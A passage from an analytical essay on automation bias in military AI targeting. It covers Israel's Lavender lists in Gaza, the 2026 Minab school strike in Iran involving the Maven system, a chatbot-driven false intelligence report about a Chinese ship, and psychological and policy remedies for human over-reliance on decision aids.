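Unlike the students in the laboratory, who missed a reliable program's failures because they were looking elsewhere, these officers knew the error rate and went ahead. In the earlier model of when to stop checking, a careful operator stops only once errors seem very rare, and one in ten is far too high. Trust in the machine therefore can't be the whole explanation. The army must also have placed a high value on its officers' time or given little weight to wrongly killing a junior suspect and his family. One officer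 who defended the policy said that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

A shortage of time only partly explains the 20-second checks. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, and Dwoskin reports that some 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken them 18,500 hours, or about five 12-hour shifts each. They had other work, and a full investigation can take much longer than half an hour, but the army had time for more than 20 seconds per name. If half-hour checks caught 90% of errors, officers would have found a wrongly marked person about once in every 11 checks, or every five and a half hours of work.

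The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. By that account, it was ending just as the army gave its broad approval. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The two may have served in different units, which could explain the difference, but it is still unclear how many strikes followed the 20-second procedure.

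### What 90% leaves out

The pool of names from which the staff drew the sample matters more than the sample's size. If they checked 300 names drawn at random and found 270 correct, the true share of correct names on that list was probably between 86% and 93%. But the officers did not explain whether the sample covered people with low scores as well as high ones, or whether it left out people on whom the army had too little information to reach a verdict.

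It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a person could have links to Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted Lavender as correct when it flagged a rescue worker. They also checked its results against other intelligence, which was probably thin for people the army had not routinely tracked.

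Then officers moved the threshold. B. said that commanders "really shouted" for more targets, and that on days without enough of them the army attacked people with lower scores. A lower threshold adds names that resemble known militants less closely, so more of the added names will usually be wrong. In this example, with invented figures, the staff test a list of 20,000 and officers then extend it:

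| | Names | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List when tested | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Names added by lowering the threshold | 17,000 | 5,100 | 30% |
| Extended list | 37,000 | 7,100 | 19% |

An officer who still believed that the list was 90% accurate would be relying on a test of a different list.

Even at a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 wrong names. The Lieber Institute likewise infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. These figures don't measure how many people died by mistake, because B. described 37,000 as the peak of a changing list and the army did not attack everyone on it. They also exclude relatives and other civilians killed in strikes on correctly identified men. Two officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The test checked only whether the names were right, and the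 officers said that the man was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell.

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The IDF also said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The IDF (2024) describes three separate human decisions in a longer explanation, which it last updated in October 2026. An analyst independently examines the basis for any suggestion and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of that attack before deciding whether to strike. Under these rules, neither Lavender nor Gospel can be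 the sole basis for identifying a target.

Public evidence casts doubt on one part of the denial. In a 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had used in 2021, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the speaker also said that people made the final decisions, and he gave the talk months before the war, so the talk is not evidence of how officers behaved during it.

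The two accounts may differ because, as Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?*, the IDF was describing how the tools and procedures were meant to work, while the officers described what happened under pressure. The army had announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott doubts that its lawyers could have reviewed them properly at that rate. But those strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and some were probably on sites the army had validated before the war.

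Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that readers should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the machines had proposed. The IDF's explanation does not include figures for how often they rejected targets or how long reviews took.

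### From three minutes to five hours

Dwoskin's investigation draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. It reports a much wider range of checking times. Many analysts at the target centre had to vet recommendations from Lavender and Gospel, which took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one.

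One soldier told Dwoskin that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. This person said the army first "cut the work in half" and then sometimes "cut all the work".

Later reviewers could not easily make up for this because, according to a former senior official, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to be more careful with the machine's suggestions would not have known which ones they were. An internal audit had found that a language program was less accurate than a human officer.

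Software also influenced estimates of civilian harm. One unit had to assess about 50 buildings by comparing the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the ratio was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier who described this pointed out that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead.

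Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, cite Dwoskin's investigation to argue that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Dwoskin's evidence shows that 20-second reviews were not universal. But it also includes an independent report of officers checking only that a target was male, so it is better evidence that checking varied widely than that the officers' account was wrong. The point about commanders is stronger, and Abraham's sources largely agree with it. Commanders could have accepted a 10% error rate and also left officers only seconds to check each name.

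### Automation bias or an order

An officer shows automation bias if she accepts the machine's label when the rules require her to examine the evidence. If her orders are to accept the label, her behaviour may look the same, but it is not evidence of how much she trusts the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat over-reliance as human error unless official procedures tell operators to follow the machine without thinking.

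Most of the reported evidence from Gaza suggests that soldiers relied on the target lists because of orders. The army approved the lists, lowered the standard of confirmation and pressed for more targets. There are also some signs that individual soldiers deferred to the machine. B. had faith in it, and some soldiers skipped even the reduced check. B. said the work was easier because the machine "did it coldly", an example of the moral distance that Cummings had warned about.

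An order to defer can result from trusting a machine that has performed well. If the officers' account is right, whoever approved the lists saw a good test result and stopped asking for more evidence, even as the threshold changed. In that case, the over-reliance was mainly theirs, much as the US Army was more to blame than its crews for trusting Patriot. This would also explain why Israeli personnel showed no automation bias in an experiment that asked for their own judgment, while officers in the war approved names in seconds.

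Some critics doubt that excessive trust was the main problem. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that political leaders already wanted destruction on this scale and that AI supplied the means and an appearance of legality. The essay cites a press account that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and asked why it had not struck 5,000. On this view, the people in charge knew about the errors and accepted them. The reported test of Lavender suggests that accuracy mattered to someone, although a commander who mainly wanted legal cover might have ordered the same test.

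### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

An Associated Press investigation of internal company data, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. The total does not show how much of this use involved targets, or whether anyone checked the results.

The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, 2026), which is more consistent with an accepted error rate than with inattentive operators. Its 24 witnesses are more persuasive than the six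 in Abraham's 2024 article, but the film is not fully independent of that article because Abraham worked on both.

Lawyers are arguing over the same disputed facts. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about targets. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The analysis relies on other people's descriptions of the system, so it does not confirm how long officers spent on each name.

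RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued in 2024 that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. The most useful evidence would be the test sample, the dates when officers changed the threshold, and any logs of how long they spent on each name and how many they rejected.

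## 2026: the war with Iran and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces alone hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, compared with the roughly 36 an hour that the Israeli army announced at the start of the war in Gaza. According to the US military's preliminary findings, the targets US forces hit in Iran included a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and started an argument about whether the Americans had relied too much on AI.

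### A thousand targets in a day

The first-day figure comes from Bloomberg's investigation of the school strike, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The pace then fell but stayed high. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) puts the total at 5,500 by March 11. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

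Commanders kept up this pace with help from the Maven Smart System, the decision aid that an American corps had used to process targets with about 20 people. Maven suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates, ranked them by importance, and recommended weapons and units to strike them. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude contributed as part of Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that Claude did not draw up target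 lists. The accounts may differ partly because people disagree about what counts as suggesting a target, for example when Claude summarises the file on a building and an officer then nominates the building.

People still had to approve every attack. A former senior defense official told the Post that legal advisers review each nominated target and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, then approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

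The pace of the first day's strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the targets, because officers had probably approved many of them in advance. If one commander had instead approved 1,000 targets in a single day, he would have had 86 seconds for each.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances, according to the Post. A play area was visible by 2017, and Bloomberg found painted walls and a soccer pitch in an image from 2018.

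Nobody entered these changes in MIDB, the official US target database. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. It also reports that an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to MIDB. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. A US official told AP that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

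It is less clear what they thought it was. One person told the Post that officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, and didn't know whether the missile had gone astray or the intelligence was wrong. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that Central Command used outdated information to create the coordinates.

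Reviewers should have had another chance to find the mistake shortly before the war. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026), they would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. A fuller check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional. It isn't publicly known whether anyone requested either check for Minab.

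Analysts were short of time. CNN reported in July that Pentagon leaders had pressed officers for targets as the war approached. A summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, adds that analysts first updated their information on mobile targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these posed the most direct threat. This order was sensible, since a launcher's position may be out of date within hours. But when the war began, analysts had not reached many lower-priority sites, including Minab, and some of the information on these sites was ten years old.

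Both databases carried warnings to update information on Iranian targets before using it. CNN's sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The commanders went ahead anyway, which the sources attributed to "expediency" (The New Arab, 2026, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

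Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said people in the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

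A team of ten might also have missed the school, because each member would have had 100 first-day targets to check using the same outdated database. But the team would have been looking specifically for civilians, which one person could not have done for 1,000 targets.

The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor, around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Teachers had been phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

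### How many people died

Most of the early death tolls came from Iranian officials. Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) gave a toll of at least 165 civilians, and the Post cited Iranian state media for a toll of at least 175 people. CNN attributed a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults to state media, but AP gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead.

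The most careful count appears to be by Airwars, as described by AP. Over several months, the group identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. If that range is right, no more than 134 children died, so the figure of 168 children is probably the total misreported as the number of children.

### Human error or reliance on AI

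A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and submitted findings in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command then held on to them. Cohen's sources said leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although one official said the investigation was meant to replace it. The Pentagon had still not published the findings in late September, so the competing explanations come mainly from anonymous officials.

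| Account | Main cause of the strike | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor (Albergotti) | Analysts missed changes at a site chosen in advance | AI was not to blame and might have caught the mistake |
| Los Angeles Times (through The Decoder) | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Not a stated cause |
| CNN (Cohen) | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Not a stated cause |
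| Bloomberg (through Erfan) | Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours, and some expected it to flag old data |
| Palantir, which makes Maven | Not stated | There is no evidence that the software was at fault |

Semafor's sources have a good argument that no algorithm mistook the school for a military base. The US had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades, and the Minab compound was probably on it long before Maven existed. AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, but the compound was a known, fixed site. An internet search might have prevented the strike, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

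This argument does not rule out over-reliance, because people can also rely on a machine to check an old target. Albergotti wrote in March, and Bloomberg reported six months later that some staff had done so. A machine can also recommend an old target. Klare writes that the military added the site to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That is compatible with Semafor's account if Maven took an existing entry from the database and ranked it with the others.

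Erfan's headline blames AI for the strike, which goes further than the findings it describes. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may be a fair description of what Maven was supposed to do, but Central Command's staff may not have understood it that way.

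### Was it an omission error?

The strike involved an omission error if a reviewer missed the school because Maven did not flag a problem. Interviews could establish this if a reviewer said they would have checked recent images of the site but relied on Maven instead. Computer logs could show whether reviewers opened those images, and whether they opened such images more often before they had Maven.

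Bloomberg's report provides some of this evidence. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. But the report, as Erfan summarises it, does not establish that these staff reviewed the site, or that they would have checked it had they not expected this. They may have had no time to check, whatever they thought of Maven, because they had only minutes for work that used to take hours.

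Several facts that critics cite are not evidence of an omission error. Maven was in use that day and may have ranked the school as a target, but a reviewer could have made the same mistake with a paper list. The intelligence was old, which explains why the entry was wrong but not why nobody checked it. Staff cuts and time pressure could lead people to approve targets without checking them properly, even if they didn't trust the software.

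CNN's account suggests the opposite of an omission error. If commanders carried on after seeing a warning in the databases that the intelligence was old, they rejected a correct warning. Both accounts can be true, because the warning covered Iranian targets in general and Maven apparently gave no specific alert about Minab. Senior commanders may also have bypassed the general warning while staff below them waited for a specific one. But an analyst who had seen the general warning could hardly claim to have missed the problem because Maven gave no specific alert.

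If Maven had no function for detecting old intelligence, the staff who expected an alert misunderstood the machine. People who trust a machine to do one thing can come to trust it to do another, as the Army did with Patriot. Maven gathered and ranked information quickly, and its users may have assumed that it also checked the information. Nobody has reported why they expected an alert, so attributing this to Maven's good performance is only a guess.

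There is a stronger case that the military as a whole over-relied on its target list. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to look at a recent satellite image of a site and search for the site online. Checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, which 25 analysts could do in one ten-hour day. Buildings don't move, so the analysts could have started months earlier. The check would have been worth the time, and the 2019 analyst had shown that it could reveal the school.

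People made the database entry and failed to correct it, so this kind of over-reliance can happen without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Maven work, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. The shortage of skilled reviewers therefore began well before Hegseth's cuts.

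AI may still have contributed to the deaths by making so many strikes possible. With a slower process, commanders might have attacked 200 sites on the first day and left Minab for later, or given analysts time to look at it. Even if Maven made no mistakes and nobody deferred to it, it could increase civilian deaths by helping the military strike targets from an unreliable list faster.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

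The evidence that someone wrongly accepted a machine's answer is stronger in another incident from the same war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that US forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events:

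1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
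4. Commanders prepared an operation. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They discovered the chatbot's error and called off the boarding.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of its four sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about a war is that source's opinion, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

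The chatbot was a decision aid, and the analyst made a commission error by accepting its wrong answer. The analyst probably also over-relied on it, because officials found the mistake by examining intelligence that the analyst could presumably have examined too. Public accounts do not explain why the analyst trusted the chatbot. It may have given good answers for months, or the analyst may have been in a hurry.

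The commanders who received the report apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced its main claim, so they were trusting an analyst and a familiar format rather than the chatbot. Senior Israeli commanders had the same difficulty when reports about targets in Gaza did not show which recommendations came from an algorithm. Using AI to write the report may also have removed a check, because an analyst who has to set out the evidence in her own words may notice that it does not support the conclusion.

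Officials had a better chance to catch this error than the one at Minab, because they were planning a single operation against a ship from a nuclear-armed country and had an obvious reason to double-check. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day, and apparently nobody who helped develop those targets realised it was unusual.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint standard for catching them. A near miss that officials discovered cannot show how often such mistakes go undetected.

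### More AI to check the targets

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before an attack. Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself.

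These changes could have saved the school. Software that compared the old entry with recent images or public maps would have had a good chance of finding the playground. But if the software examines the same old file that misled the analysts, it is not an independent check and is likely to repeat their mistake.

The benefit also depends on whether analysts keep checking the targets themselves. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 planned targets are wrong and that analysts now catch 60 of those 100. Suppose also that new software catches 50 of them, and that its misses are independent of the analysts' misses.

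| Who checks the targets | Wrong targets that remain, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone, catching 60% | 40 |
| Analysts as careful as before, with the software | 20 |
| Analysts who now catch only 30%, with the software | 35 |
| The software alone | 50 |

The software halves the number of mistakes when analysts are careful, but if they leave the checking to the software, there are more mistakes than before. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to find old intelligence even before it had this function, and they have more reason to expect it now. If the new checks work well for a year, the staff may stop making their own.

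False alarms could cause a different problem. If the software in this example also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 valid targets, it produces 495 false alarms along with 50 correct ones. Only about one flag in eleven would point to a real mistake, and analysts under pressure might start to dismiss them all. More flags also will not help if commanders can ignore them. CNN's sources said that in February commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence because they wanted targets quickly.

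## Attempts to prevent over-reliance, from the 1990s to December 2026

The checks that the US military added to Maven after the Minab strike will help only if analysts also keep doing their own checks. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied ways to keep people checking a machine's output, mostly in simulators. Governments started later and have mostly written rules about human judgment. Almost every remedy slows people down, and armed forces use these machines largely to save time.

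### Giving the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried temporarily switching off a program that monitored engines in a flight task. Participants did three 30-minute sessions of the task, which was much like the one used in 1993. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. Members of another group had to do so only if they had been catching too few of the program's failures. For the control groups, the program ran throughout.

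Every group caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task by hand for a spell caught significantly more afterwards. The manual work may have reminded people that engines go wrong. It probably didn't help by renewing their skill, because participants in the 1993 experiment could already detect faults well by hand. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual work, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

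Ten minutes out of 90 is 11% of the working time, and for those minutes a unit has only a person's speed and accuracy. Officers reviewing a planned target list could accept that. A Patriot crew could not take over from the computer during a missile salvo, though it could practise in the long quiet hours. The plant operators Bainbridge described, who switched to manual control on the night shift, had apparently found this remedy for themselves.

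### Planting test cases

Airports have long used software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, a message reveals that the threat was a test.

The method addresses people's tendency to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's later work suggests that people find more targets when targets are common partly because they are readier to report one, so they also raise more false alarms. No machine advised the volunteers, so the experiment tested the effect of rarity rather than deference to machines. But a good decision aid rarely makes errors, so the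 errors it does make are easy to miss for the same reason.

An army could plant wrong recommendations in a target list in the same way. In the earlier example of three reviewers, a person who always looked approved 20% of bad targets, and one who usually deferred approved 76%. Twenty planted targets would be enough to tell such people apart, since the careful reviewer would approve about four and the deferential one about 15. Planting 20 targets in a list of 1,000 adds 2% to the reviewing time.

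A planted target could be attacked by mistake, so the software would have to withdraw every one before it reached a weapon, including those that a reviewer had approved. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes, or reject more valid targets to be safe.

### Accountability for accuracy

Commanders could also hold people accountable for their results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify either their overall performance or a specific aspect of it. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for quick responses or for following the moving target did not reduce these errors.

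An army that judges a targeting cell by how many targets it processes is holding it accountable for the wrong thing. The Israeli commanders who reportedly shouted for more targets made this mistake.

Accountability seems to work by making people put in more effort. Skitka's team found only a weak relationship between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the team thought such beliefs matter most when the contradictory data are in plain view. When people have to look for the data, attention and effort matter much more.

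The remedy worked less well with professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would be accountable, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. The more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

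Accountability leads officers to check more, which takes time. It can also make an officer defer more to the machine if she expects more blame for overruling it than for following it. To prevent this, commanders would have to ask whether she looked at the evidence, even when the strike turned out well.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested training that exposed people to an aid's failures. The 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid failed on rare occasions for some participants and never for the others. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant data participants opened before accepting a diagnosis.

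Participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses significantly more, but still not always enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, though many others who had checked too little did not follow it.

This training could break the loop between success and inattention, because the trainer makes sure the trainee notices a failure. It does not slow decisions in combat. Its main drawback is that it takes training hours, which armies have often been reluctant to provide. Trainers would also need to include each important kind of failure, since distrust of one function may not carry over to others. After 2003, the US Army took a similar approach by teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications.

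Soldiers who see too many failures in training could learn to ignore a useful machine. The warning about wrong labels may have had this effect on some of the Australian trainees.

### Changing what the operator sees

Design can greatly change how the same person behaves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which pilots were given a checklist with an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. When the checklist was automated, 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% when it was traditional.

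One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared this with other ways of making people think, such as delaying the advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which suggests that soldiers under pressure would look for ways around them.

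People may also become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A first judgment also does not stop later deference, as shown by the pathologists who replaced their own estimates with worse ones from the AI.

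Having reviewers decide before they see the software's advice can be very slow. In the earlier example of 600 proposed targets an hour, two reviewers could keep up if each approval took ten seconds. If they first spent 50 seconds judging each target independently, the unit would need ten reviewers. If the software hid its advice for only a random tenth of the targets, the average would be 15 seconds per target and three reviewers would be enough. The unit would also have a record of what reviewers decide without the software, which it needs to measure over-reliance.

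Operators can use a displayed confidence level much faster. For *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids by presenting dynamic system confidence information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a wrong decision. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the final decisions.

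A confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one region can produce wrong answers with high confidence scores in another. Its example is Maven, whose early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. The software was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there.

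Explaining an AI's recommendations does not always reduce over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports experiments with 731 people, many of them solving mazes, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out. For a soldier, an outline around a rocket launcher in an image may therefore be more useful than a paragraph about why the software flagged a house.

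Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways of slowing the operator down. The first is a reflection machine, which shows her questions about her decision instead of another recommendation. One question might be which sign of a military vehicle she has seen for herself. The second is to show her a "defeater", a reason to doubt the advice in this case, such as the software's lack of data on vehicles of this type. The researchers expect both to reduce automation bias, but a reminder can easily become routine. In Skitka's experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each message made no significant difference. A question about the particular target may work better, though an operator who sees 200 such questions a day could start answering without thinking.

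Alerts that tell a supervisor to pay attention have a similar weakness. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features and that the effect of the changes was unclear. American regulators opened another investigation four months after the recall.

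### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

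This flexibility lets the same rule cover a homing missile and a ship's last-second defences, but it also makes the rule hard to break. The directive's requirements for realistic testing, trained operators and understandable controls are more specific, but they do not limit how often an operator may accept a wrong target.

The 90 days that President Trump gave the Pentagon to revise the directive ended in early September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write the 2023 policy into law. If Congress passed it, a later administration could not remove the policy's requirements by revising the directive.

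### Automation bias in international texts

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This clause, which Kahn and colleagues quote, therefore covers decision aids as well as weapons. But it does not say how much bias is too much, and the declaration is not legally binding.

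The draft under discussion at the UN talks covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. That would leave out decision aids such as Lavender and Maven, although most of the evidence of over-reliance comes from aids of this kind.

Under the May 2025 working draft of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, states were to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible". The December version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), kept the qualifier but changed the measures to "prevent and mitigate". Prevention is easier to claim than detection, although it sounds stronger, because a state can say it is preventing a bias by running a course but must measure the bias to detect it. The December draft also called for realistic simulations and for training of operators and commanders.

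Delegates disagreed about when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people could sometimes exercise it before the weapon selected a target. If so, the commander's decision about where and for how long to activate the weapon is the judgment that matters, and changes to an operator's screen would come too late to prevent over-reliance. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", and to keep its references to preventing bias. ICRC (2026), the working paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, highlighted the draft's requirements that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

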